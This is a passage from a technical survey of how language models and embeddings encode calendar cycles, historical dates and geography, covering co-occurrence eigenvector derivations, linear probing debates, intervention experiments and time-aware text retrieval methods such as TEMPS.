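| 3 | 0.022 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.013 | 6% |
| 5 and 6 | 0.008 and 0.006 | 7% together |

A plot of the top two components shows only the first wave, a circle with the months 30 degrees apart. The second wave completes two cycles a year and produces the saddle, and the others add finer ripples. A shorter reach makes the ripples relatively stronger. With σ = 0.2, a little over a month, the first pair of components has only 1.8 times the variance of the second pair.

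Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) checked this on a smaller Wikipedia corpus of 17 million words in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. The typical step between neighbouring months was 31 degrees in the first plane and 66 degrees in the second, compared with 30 and 60 in the derivation. Across the top four components, the cosine between a month's predicted and actual position averaged 0.96, and 0.35 when they shuffled the month labels.

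### History has two ends

Years don't form a ring, because the last year doesn't connect to the first. The solutions are still waves, but their frequencies must satisfy conditions at the two ends, so they are no longer whole multiples of π. Each frequency also gives only one component instead of a pair. For σ = 1, Karkada and colleagues' formulas make the first component a sine wave with a frequency of 2.03 and the second a cosine wave with a frequency of 3.29, shifted so that it averages zero. On a ring, both frequencies would be π, or 3.14.

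If the years 1700 to 2020 take up the scale from −1 to 1, the first two coordinates are as follows.

| Year | Position | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1700 | −1 | −0.73 | −0.54 |
| 1780 | −0.5 | −0.69 | −0.02 |
| 1860 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1940 | 0.5 | 0.69 | −0.02 |
| 2020 | 1 | 0.73 | −0.54 |

The points trace a horseshoe. The slower first wave keeps 1700 and 2020 far apart, whereas on a ring they would be neighbours. The third and later components bend the horseshoe back and forth into the winding curve that Modell and colleagues saw in GPT-2.

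Gurnee and colleagues instead explain the ripples by their usefulness to the model. Giving each of 150 character counts its own direction would take too many dimensions. Spacing the counts along a straight line would either crowd neighbouring counts together or require some very long vectors. A curve that winds through six dimensions keeps neighbours distinguishable while the vectors stay about equally long. The researchers got the same ripples in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled all the others.

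The two accounts share most of their mathematics. Both start with a similarity that depends only on how far apart two items are, and compress it into a few dimensions. They differ about where the similarity comes from. Word co-occurrence cannot directly produce the curve for character counts, because no word stands for "42 characters into the line". So a rippled curve alone is not evidence that word statistics shaped a representation.

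### Reading a year off the curve

A linear probe for the year has to combine these waves into a straight line. On the idealised curve for 1700 to 2020, a probe that uses only the first component has a typical error of about 20 years, mostly because the sine wave flattens and turns back near the ends. Adding the third component reduces the error to about 9 years, and adding the fifth to about 5. The even-numbered components don't help, because they have the same value for years equally far before and after 1860.

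Karkada and colleagues proved that, for items on a ring, some linear probe on the R slowest waves leaves at most about 0.61/R of the variance unexplained, so ten waves are enough for an R² of about 0.94. The error shrinks more slowly than on an open line because the probe must also reproduce the jump from the last item back to the first. In two dimensions, the bound falls only as one over the square root of the number of components, so reading a position on a map takes many more components than reading a date.

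They also tested probes on Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, training on 60 random years and testing on the rest. The training error fell at about the predicted rate as the probe used more components. But with 60 components, as many as there were training years, the probe fitted those years exactly and its error on the other years rose sharply. The same kind of overfitting lets a probe find positions in random vectors. A penalty on large weights removed this peak in test error.

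### Maps and the night sky

If the items form a regular grid and the association between two items depends only on the distance between them, each direction across the grid behaves much like a line of years, and the grid becomes a sheet whose cross-sections bend into horseshoes. In Karkada and colleagues' calculations, the middle of the grid keeps its layout while the edges curl.

Real places are not evenly spaced, so no formula gives their coordinates. For the 48 contiguous US states, the team built an artificial table in which the association between two states depends only on the distance between their centres, and computed its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors vary slowly across the country, so neighbouring states get similar values. The team found similar large-scale patterns in the resulting maps and those from real models, though they chose the table's two constants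 by eye and judged the match the same way.

Storan and colleagues extended the proof from shifts along a ring or grid to other symmetries, including rotations of a sphere. If the association between stars depends only on the angle between them in the sky, the first three components give a star's position on a sphere, and the next five and the seven after those vary on finer scales across it. The team found this pattern in five of seven language models, using hidden states that other researchers had collected. Word embeddings trained on four astronomy books, with 131,000 tokens in total, also placed the objects roughly where they belong in the sky. The average cosine between true and recovered positions was 0.55, about what the idealised calculation gives for so little text.

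### What is proved and what is observed

The proofs cover embeddings computed directly from the co-occurrence table and require the association to depend only on separation. The simplest version also assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the eigenvalues in the Wikipedia table are negative. Karkada and colleagues have a weaker assumption that allows for this, but their predictions for real text use the simpler one. As a result, these predictions usually get the relative strengths of the waves right but not the overall scale.

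There is no proof for larger models. The team compared the predicted shapes with the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, and found the circle of months and the curve of years. For the map of states, they also tested the sentence embeddings of EmbeddingGemma. According to several earlier studies, transformers learn statistics of word pairs before more complex patterns. The predictions may agree with the larger models because later learning builds on the existing layout.

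### Deleting the links between months

The circle does not come only from how often months appear near each other. Karkada and colleagues set every entry for a pair of months in the table to 0, as if the months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. This has about the same effect as removing the sentences that mention two months. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for the 25,000 words in the vocabulary. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the similarities between their vectors nearly matched the original entries. They left "May" out of this analysis because it is also a verb.

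Other words supply the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. In the seasons example, suppose all the entries between seasons are 0, but four other words, "ski", "blossom", "beach" and "harvest", have entries of 1, 0.4 and 0.1 with the seasons, following the same rule as before. If winter and "ski" get the number 1, summer and "beach" get −1, and all the other words get 0, the weighted sum for winter is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, which comes entirely from "ski" and "beach". The list is therefore still an eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 0.9, and the seasons still form a circle even though the entries between them are 0.

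In the general version of this argument, the time of year is a hidden variable. Each seasonal word is most common at a certain date and rarer away from it. Two words that peak at similar times therefore co-occur more often than chance, and their association depends only on the time between their peaks. The more seasonal words a vocabulary has, the larger the eigenvalues of the yearly waves. Deleting the associations between the twelve months changes only 144 entries in the table of word associations, so in a large enough vocabulary it barely changes the top eigenvectors, which an embedding of moderate size keeps.

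A smaller test supports this explanation. The team recovered the order of the months using only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, with the links between months still set to 0. They did not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen". Because they chose the seasonal words for their similarity to the months' embeddings, the test shows that the rest of the vocabulary encodes the calendar redundantly, but not that any small set of words would be enough. Earlier work found a similar effect with analogies, which still work after all sentences containing both words of a pair are removed.

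Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found the circle of months in a different kind of network. The network takes a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage, compresses it into 1,000 numbers, and then reconstructs the list. "Christmas" and "summer" lay next to the months they go with, so "December" in the input helps the network reconstruct "Christmas".

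In these networks, the circle depends on compression. Prieto and colleagues trained such networks on twelve artificial items with the same kind of cyclic correlations. The items formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions and opposite pairs when it had six to ten. With twelve dimensions, each item got its own direction and there was no circle. Cyclic statistics therefore produce a circle only if the training objective or a shortage of dimensions makes the network use them.

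### Where real text is uneven

Real text satisfies the symmetry only approximately. Storan and colleagues replaced each entry for a pair of months with the average for all pairs the same distance apart. These averages explained 87% of the variance in the real entries, and the rest comes from differences between particular months. The curve for historical years has visible kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them.

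Words with two meanings also distort the shape. In static embeddings, "May" lies off the circle because most of the words near it in text have nothing to do with the calendar. The same distortion appears in Gemma when the prompt is only the word "May", but it fades from layer to layer when the prompt is "The month of the year is May". Theories based on word pairs cannot explain this correction, because it depends on the context.

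Other distortions come from how a model splits text into tokens. Gemma splits years into single digits, so its vectors for 1735, 1835 and 1935 are unusually similar. The strongest component of its vectors for the states mainly separates two-token names, such as "West Virginia" and "New York", from the rest. Karkada and colleagues had to exclude this component to see the map. They mapped only states, so they did not measure whether frequently mentioned cities distort the map as the world wars distort the curve of years.

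### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

The derivation gives positions for the seven weekday names but doesn't establish whether the points between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues found some evidence that they do. In Mistral, the state for "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday, and the state for "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday, as if the circle represented time continuously through the week.

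Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this idea in three models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model sentences like "It was 9 am on Monday" and compared the states for different hours. Clock time shifted the weekday's position around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Almost all the variation with the hour (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the ring.

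They also moved the model's internal state on prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving it halfway along the ring towards the next day changed the predicted time by about a minute. Moving it the same distance outside the ring, in the direction that separates late from early hours, changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore encodes the time of day in a different direction from the day of the week.

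Uncertainty about the day doesn't fill the gaps between days on the ring either. With prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the state stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring as the odds became more even. In nearly 33,000 excerpts from web pages, the preceding text shifted all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted this shift, the days formed seven separate clusters.

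They conclude that the ring consists of seven states in a circle. Their weakest evidence is that the model's later layers respond least to small changes near each weekday. This suggests separate states, but some of the pattern arises because the weekdays are separate words in the output vocabulary. They also point out that weekdays are discrete by nature, so the result may not carry over to continuous quantities like colour.

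### Circles and calendar arithmetic

A circle suits calendar arithmetic because adding two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. Engels and colleagues asked models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10, so having them doesn't guarantee that a model can use them.

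To test whether the two larger models use the circle, the team moved the hidden state of the weekday or month in the question to another position on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with an average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the entire state.

But the models may not do the arithmetic by rotation. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced how Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" The model combines the two inputs at the last token in layer 18, but a circle for the answer appeared at that token only from about layer 22. At layer 18, the model instead appears to add 6 and 8 to get 14, which later layers convert to February.

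The evidence comes from copying part of the hidden state from one prompt to another. When Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14. Across month questions, it gave either the expected sum or a number exactly 100 too high in over 60% of cases. When they did the reverse, copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". The model had often computed the right sum even for questions it got wrong, such as twenty months after October, and its only error was in converting the sum to a month.

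These findings are compatible if the circle identifies the month in the question and a general-purpose mechanism does the addition. Engels and colleagues changed the state of the month token, while Feucht and colleagues studied the last token, where the model computes the answer.

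## What it shows when dates and coordinates can be decoded

The best-known evidence that language models encode time and space comes from Gurnee and Tegmark's *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023). They trained linear probes on six collections of 20,000 to 40,000 names each, including the Caspian Sea and Cleopatra, and recovered many of the locations and dates. They concluded that language models have "basic ingredients of a world model", meaning a model of the things that text describes and not only of the text. Other researchers have since recovered much of the same information with far simpler tools, so the debate is now about what a successful probe proves.

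### The original probes

Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name through the Llama-2 language models, which Meta released in 2023, and recorded the hidden state of the name's last token at every layer. They then trained a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of the place, or the date of the person or event, from these hidden states. The table gives R² for the smallest and largest models on names held out of the probe's training.

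| Collection | Names | Predicted quantity | 7 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | latitude and longitude | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | latitude and longitude | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | latitude and longitude | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | year of death | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | release date | 0.79 | 0.89 |
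| News headlines | 28,389 | publication date | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Small neural networks used as probes did little better than linear models. Asking the model for the location before giving the name made almost no difference, but putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the scores.

Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that a probe could succeed even if the model contained no map. Suppose the model has one direction that means "in France" and another that means "in Japan". A probe could give the French direction a weight of 47 and the Japanese direction a weight of 36, which are roughly the two countries' latitudes. It would then place every French town at latitude 47 and still score well. The model would encode only which country each town is in, and the probe would have learned the countries' positions from its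 training data.

To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left out one country at a time and asked the probe to place it. They measured the share of other places whose predictions were closer to the true location than the place's own prediction. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the share was 7% for countries in the probe's training data and 16% for countries left out. Guessing gives 50%. The probes put a missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They conceded that a hierarchy of labels, such as continents and regions, could produce the same result.

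### Newer models and commercial embeddings

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, repeated the geography test on 17 models from five families, including Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3, with 0.6 billion to 72 billion parameters. Probes recovered latitude and longitude from all of them, with R² between 0.43 and 0.68, and scored near zero when the researchers shuffled the coordinates. The scores did not rise with model size. The smallest model scored 0.53 for latitude and 0.67 for longitude, and the largest scored 0.58 and 0.45. But the test used only 45 cities, too few to compare the scores with those for Llama-2 or to detect modest differences between models. Wu and colleagues also did not run the probes on static embeddings.

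Outside researchers cannot probe the strongest commercial models because the companies do not publish the hidden states, but they can test the text embeddings that companies sell. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues did this without training a probe in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (September 2026). They chose a few pairs of opposite examples, such as a far northern and a far southern place, subtracted one embedding from the other in each pair, and added up the differences. The cosine between the resulting direction and the embedding of any other place is a score for how far north that place lies.

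With only two pairs and a Google embedding model, the scores correlated at 0.80 with true latitude and 0.94 with true longitude across a set of famous places. The method clearly failed on the Statue of Liberty, perhaps because the statue has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are ordinary words. For time, the team used US presidents' State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. With three pairs of speeches and a Voyage AI model, the method ordered about 90% of all pairs of speeches correctly.

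Longitude wraps around the globe, so no straight axis can represent all of it. Feuerstein and colleagues therefore split a set of large cities into three stretches and recovered the order of the cities along each one. The correlations were 0.79 from Manhattan to Budapest, 0.70 from Budapest to Tokyo, and 0.93 from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The last stretch crosses the line where longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees, so the embeddings may represent longitude as a circle.

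### What word statistics and spelling already give

Researchers were recovering geography from text before large language models existed. In 2009 Louwerse and Zwaan recovered the relative positions of cities from word co-occurrence statistics. Louwerse and Benesh later reported that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the layout of Middle-earth. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard found limited geographic information in small language models and suggested that it came from co-occurrence statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark thought these studies were too small to settle the matter, because they covered a few hundred cities and used models at least 100 times smaller than the largest Llama-2.

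Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, therefore reran the probes on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists of places and historical figures, using static embeddings instead of hidden states. The simplest version, which averages the static vectors of the words in a name, explained about half the variance (R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death).

Two people called John Smith have the same averaged name vector. Barenholtz also used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate static vector for each Wikipedia article. Training adjusts an article's vector to predict which articles it is linked with and which words appear around links to it. The table compares the methods on the names that have a Wikipedia2Vec vector. The typical error is the median, so half of the predictions have a smaller error.

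| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Typical error | R², year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 years |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
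| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The article vectors match Pythia, an older open language model, in R² on coordinates, and they match Llama-2 on year of death. But Pythia's typical error for places is half as large as theirs. R² squares the errors, so a few places put on the wrong continent lower it more than many moderate misses do. Presumably Pythia makes more very large errors, while the article vectors are imprecise everywhere.

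Barenholtz acknowledges that the comparison also favours the article vectors in two ways. Each vector already belongs to a known place or person, whereas a language model has to work out from the name which one is meant. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place names. Barenholtz therefore treats them as proof that fixed word associations can support most of the probes' performance, not as a fair comparison with a transformer.

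The spelling of a place's name is a good clue to its location, because it reveals the name's language, which narrows down the region. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) trained predictors only on counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. The predictors reached an R² of 0.61 for places worldwide, 0.46 for the US and 0.33 for New York. Llama-2's scores of 0.22 and 0.36 for New York are no clear improvement on spelling, so they are not evidence of a city map. For the world and the US, the probes recovered 63–77% of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained, so Llama-2 adds a good deal to what is visible in the name.

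### Countries and centuries

Barenholtz then examined what the language models' extra accuracy consists of. Country alone accounts for 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude, so guessing the average position of each place's country would be more accurate than Llama-2. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2's predictions and the true positions was 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, compared with 0.06 and 0.05 for GloVe. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama-2's predictions with its average prediction for that country, R² rose from 0.88 to about 0.93, which means the detail within countries was mostly noise.

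This is even more true of dates. The historical figures died over a span of almost 3,000 years, so knowing the century is enough for an R² of almost exactly 1. Within a century, no representation had a correlation above 0.14. Llama-2's typical error is 84 years, even though its R² of 0.82 looks like evidence of a timeline.

Like the probes, language models' answers are far more reliable for coarse location than for fine location. *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand coordinates, asked 14 models from about 2025 to match coordinates to places. GPT-5.1 got the country right 81% of the time, the province 61% and the city 13%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 97%, 73% and 23%. Reading coordinates as digits is a different skill from placing a name, and the test doesn't measure the hidden states that the probes use.

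However, the low correlations within countries understate what Llama-2 encodes about location. A probe trained on the whole world mostly learns to separate countries, because nearly all the variance in position is between them. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything that a linear model could predict from a place's country, then trained a new probe on the remainder. Its R² was at most 0.01, but within countries its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Even perfect predictions of the differences within countries would have an R² of only about 0.04, because those differences make up about 4% of the total variance.

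Barenholtz then removed what GloVe vectors could predict beyond the country. The correlations fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Most of the fine detail in Llama-2's states is therefore absent from averaged word vectors, at least in a form that a linear model can decode. This is good evidence that the transformer's advantage goes beyond sorting places by country more accurately.

The detail may still consist of finer labels. In the US, for example, a model could encode which state a town is in but not where in the state it is. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) introduces a probe that searches for the functions of location that are easiest to read from the hidden states. In Llama-2, some were easier to read than latitude or longitude, and many of those picked out individual states. For release dates, the same method picked out decades.

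### Leaving out a continent

A country left out of training still has neighbours in the data, so as a harder test Barenholtz trained probes on four continents and tested them on the fifth. Every representation then did worse than always guessing the average. Llama-2 had an R² of −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and GloVe had −0.52 and −0.89. For the Americas, Llama-2's typical error in longitude was 153 degrees. Most places there are around 90 degrees west, so the probe seems to have put them near 60 degrees east, probably close to the average longitude in its training data.

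When Barenholtz left out whole periods of history, the language models did slightly better than the static vectors, with an R² of 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, while all the static vectors scored below zero. The article vectors, which had matched Llama-2 on familiar periods, scored −0.27. Feuerstein and colleagues found the same weakness in commercial embeddings of news articles from 2020 to 2025. An axis built from two dates put the days between them in order but failed for days before or after. They concluded that the axis follows the changing topics of the news rather than time in general.

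But a linear probe can fail in this way even if the representation is a perfect map. Consider the idealised horseshoe that word statistics predict for the years 1700 to 2020, which keeps every year in its proper place along a curve. On a scale where 1700 is −1, 1860 is 0 and 2020 is 1, a probe can fit the years 1700, 1780 and 1860 exactly with the formula

position = −0.58 − 0.15 × first coordinate + 0.97 × second coordinate.

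This probe places 1940 at about 1750 and 2020 at about 1670 when applied to the other half of the curve. The second coordinate rises until 1860 and then falls, and the probe was trained only on the rise. A map of the world in a model's hidden states probably bends too, so a probe trained on four continents could misplace a fifth even if the model had placed it correctly. The failures show that the models don't store latitude and longitude along straight directions that hold everywhere, but the models could still have a map.

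### Changing the decoded position

All these results concern what a probe can read. Several teams have tested whether models also use it, by changing the hidden states.

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for individual neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their probes. When they forced one such neuron in Llama-2 to different values, the model changed the decade it predicted for a famous song, film and book in sentences such as "… was written in 19". They also switched off single neurons that tracked location. For one neuron, the predictions that worsened most were mostly in descriptions of climate. For another, many were in sentences about the tallest, oldest or largest thing in Europe. The model evidently uses these neurons, but for coarse facts about regions.

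Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited how GPT-Neo, a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters, represents the positions of cities. They gave it prompts of the form "… is located in the country of" and changed the hidden state of the city's name in the middle of the network. When they pushed the state away from the city's true coordinates, as measured by their probe, the model's accuracy fell by about 50 percentage points to almost zero. Pushing it towards the true coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

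Williams cites this experiment as an example of the right kind of evidence because it weakens the correspondence between the model's states and real geography, then checks whether performance drops. The lopsided result makes it less convincing because a large enough push in a harmful direction can damage a hidden state in many ways, and Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison with random pushes for this task. They did make that comparison in a second task, where a separate classifier named the country from the model's last layer, and random changes had no effect. In that task, they also moved Tokyo to the coordinates of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, as they should if position matters, but not by enough to change the answer.

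Modell fitted a curve to Llama-2's representations of the release dates of songs, films and books, then took 1,400 works, added the vector for a chosen year to the hidden state of each title, and recorded which release year the model gave. Edits in the early and middle layers shifted the answers towards the chosen year, although the average probability of any particular year usually stayed low. The model still almost always answered with a year, except when Modell steered it towards the 1950s, so the edits did not just break it. Similarly, *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that changing a three-dimensional part of the hidden state changes the position a model gives for an object in a described scene.

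The effect on release dates dropped sharply after layer 15 of 32 and was gone by layer 20. Yet probes read the date at least as well from the later layers as from the earlier ones. By then the model has probably copied the date from the title to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer. A probe at the title in those layers would therefore detect a date that the model no longer uses.

### Associations or a map

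According to Barenholtz, the probes succeed because places in the same country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people from the same century share events and vocabulary. The words associated with a name are therefore enough to sort it into the right group. Barenholtz argues that decoding accuracy cannot show that language models have a model of the world, but doesn't claim that they lack one. The largest transformer in the comparison was the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2, and larger models may encode more than coarse groups.

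The other side can accept all the measurements and still dispute what they imply. How a system got its information doesn't determine whether it has a map. A geographer who never travelled could draw a good map from other people's letters. If word statistics contain the layout of the world, as the derivation for US states suggests, a model that compresses them may end up with that layout. The success of static vectors could then mean that they contain a rough map too. Gurnee and Tegmark guess that Llama-2 places each name relative to nearby reference points at several scales, such as countries, states and cities. With enough reference points in a consistent arrangement, a set of labels would differ little from a map.

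The remaining difference between a list of associations and a map is what the system can do with them. Both can give a place's country, but a map also gives the distance between two places that no text has ever compared. None of the intervention experiments tested this. Chen and colleagues asked only for the country, and Modell asked for the release date itself rather than for anything that follows from it.

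Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested memory separately from inference. They trained three recent open models, including GPT-OSS and Gemma 4, to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings, and withheld whole areas of each city. Models that received coordinates as text were best at reproducing descriptions from the training data, but models that received a continuous code, in which nearby locations have similar vectors, wrote better descriptions of the withheld areas. Because the researchers supplied the geometry, this doesn't show that ordinary language models have an internal map. Before the extra training, two of the three models did worse than a program that picked descriptions at random.

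In a decisive experiment, researchers would teach a model about invented towns through statements such as "Belvane is an hour's drive north of Toulouse", with names and descriptions that give no hint of the region. They would then move a town's decoded position 500 kilometres north, which would keep it in France, and ask whether it is closer to Barcelona or Paris. If the model uses a map, its answer should change from Barcelona to Paris, while its answers about the town's country and language stay the same. Random edits of equal size should not have this effect. If the model relies on labels, its answers should change only when the edit moves the town into a different labelled region.

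## Dates, order and change in text retrieval

A linear probe can read a rough date from an embedding, but a search engine that ranks by cosine similarity uses the date only through its effect on the similarity score. That effect can be small, as an example in *TEMPS* (Hassani, Romero and colleagues, 2026) shows. E5, an ordinary embedding model, ranked 127 passages from a single Wikipedia article for a query about who led the Internet Architecture Board from 1993 to 1995. It ranked the article's title first and the passage with the answer, which dates Christian Huitema's term from March 1993 to July 1995, 18th.

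### What time adds to topic

"Before 2010" and "after 2010" share a topic and a year but should retrieve different documents. Inclusion also has a direction, since everything that happened in March 2024 happened in 2024, but not the reverse. Cosine similarity gives the same score in both directions, so on its own it cannot express "before" or "within". Separate query and document vectors, as in the scheme for hierarchies, would allow the score to depend on direction, but a model would still have to learn to use them for dates.

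Other phrases need a reference date. "Last month" means March 2024 in a letter from April 2024 and March 2025 in a letter from April 2025, but a model that receives only the phrase produces the same vector in both cases.

A sentence can also stop being true while its vector stays the same. For example, "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" became false when the cyclist moved to another team.

### How ordinary embeddings handle dates

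*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) isolates the problem of outdated facts. It stores every version of 892 facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as people's teams and employers, as sentences, with the year kept separately from the text. On 468 test questions asking for the current version, a small embedding model ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time and the current one first 46% of the time. Picking at random would do about as well, since the store held about 2.1 versions of each fact. With no dates in the text, the embeddings could hardly have done better. The result therefore shows what information a common memory design for AI agents loses, but it does not measure how well embeddings represent dates.

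In *Efficient Temporal-aware Matryoshka Adaptation for Temporal Information Retrieval*, Huynh, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested six embedding models on text that contains dates, using a 2024 benchmark about Nobel Prizes in which many passages are alike except for the year. They measured ranking quality with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for relevant documents nearer the top. The models scored from 21.5 (Contriever) to 80.5 (gte-base), and keyword search scored 34.6. At least some ordinary embedding models can therefore handle explicit years.

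Huynh and colleagues suspected that averaging a query's hidden states dilutes the date, which takes up only 3.5 of about 22 tokens. Averaging the date tokens alone raised the score for three of the six models, including Contriever (to 24.5), and lowered it for the other three, including gte-base (slightly, to 79.6). This is weak evidence of dilution, because each token's hidden state already includes context from the other tokens.

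The form of the time phrase may matter more. *Q-TIE* (2026) compares two search methods on three queries. TSContriever, a version of Contriever tuned for time-sensitive questions, found a suitable document for the query with an explicit date but not for those with a date range or a relative date. Three queries illustrate the problem but are too few to establish it.

*TEMPO* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test built from 1,730 real questions on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The questions average about 300 words, and many need evidence from two periods, for example to trace how something changed. The best of 12 search systems scored 32.0, and keyword search scored 10.8. But deleting the time phrases lowered scores by only about two points on average, so most of the difficulty must lie in working out what a long question needs.

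Documents from the wrong period can also lead to worse answers than no documents. A language model's answers to the TEMPO questions scored 77.3 out of 100 without documents, 75.6 with those from the best search system, and 80.5 with the correct ones.

Holdcroft, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026), in *Difficulty-Gated Fusion of Reasoning Views for Temporal Retrieval*, had a language model rewrite each TEMPO question to spell out what it asks about time, then combined the search results for the different versions. The two strongest models they tested gained about three points, reaching 29.7 and 30.3. But Abdallah and colleagues had measured 30.0 and 30.4 for the same two models without any rewriting, so the gain may only offset a difference in setup.

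Embeddings contain some information about chronological order. Feuerstein and colleagues correctly ordered about 90% of pairs of presidential speeches with one commercial model and about 80% with another, OpenAI's ada-002. In preliminary tests, some of this information remained after they masked years, events and names. An embedding can therefore place a text in time by its vocabulary and themes. This helps to date a speech, but it may not help a search for what happened in 1995, because the answer may be in a passage written in 2020.

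### From a phrase to a bell curve

TEMPS, a system built by Hassani and colleagues, leaves the ordinary embedding model unchanged and adds a second encoder that handles only time. The second encoder's training labels are calculated from dates, so nobody has to label examples by hand.

The first step resolves each phrase to an interval of days, using a reference date called the anchor. With an anchor of 10 April 2024, "last month" becomes 1 to 31 March 2024. The second step replaces the interval with a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose mean is the interval's midpoint and whose variance is n²/12 for an interval of n days. These are the mean and variance of a uniform distribution over the interval.

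| Interval | Days | Mean (days after the start of 2024) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 31 | 75.5 | 80.1 |
| 2024 | 366 | 183 | 11,163 |

The third step compares the query's curve with the document's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the second curve accounts for the first. If the query has mean μ and variance σ², and the document has mean m and variance s², the divergence is

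D(query → document) = ½ log(s²/σ²) + (σ² + (μ − m)²)/(2s²) − ½.

For a query about March 2024 and a document about 2024, the midpoints are 107.5 days apart. The first term is ½ log(11,163/80.1) = 2.47 and the second is (80.1 + 11,556)/22,326 = 0.52, so the divergence is 2.47 + 0.52 − 0.5 = 2.49. In the reverse direction, March's small variance is in the denominator, so the second term becomes (11,163 + 11,556)/160.2 = 141.9 and the divergence is 138.9. The reverse divergence is larger because the curve for March gives almost no probability to most of the year, while the curve for the whole year covers March.

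With a flat distribution over each interval, the divergence is infinite whenever any part of the query's interval lies outside the document's, so a query that extends one day past the document's interval would count the same as one thirty years away from it.

The training label is 1/(1 + D), which is 1 for identical intervals and approaches 0 as the divergence grows.

| Query | Document | Divergence | Label |
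|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | March 2024 | 0 | 1 |
| March 2024 | 2024 | 2.5 | 0.29 |
| 2024 | 2023 | 6.0 | 0.14 |
| 2024 | 2025 | 6.0 | 0.14 |
| 2024 | 2020 | 95.6 | 0.01 |
| 2024 | March 2024 | 138.9 | 0.007 |

The table shows two weaknesses of the formula. The formula squares the distance between midpoints, so the years before and after 2024 get the same label. The divergence expresses inclusion but not order. A phrase like "before 2010" can only work if the first step turns it into an interval, which needs an artificial start.

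The direction of inclusion is also debatable. Hassani and colleagues want a document about a year to match a query about one day in it better than a document about one day matches a query about the whole year. But under their formula, a query about 2024 is closer to a document about 2020 than to one about March 2024, and someone looking for the events of 2024 would usually prefer the document about March.

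### Training the time encoder

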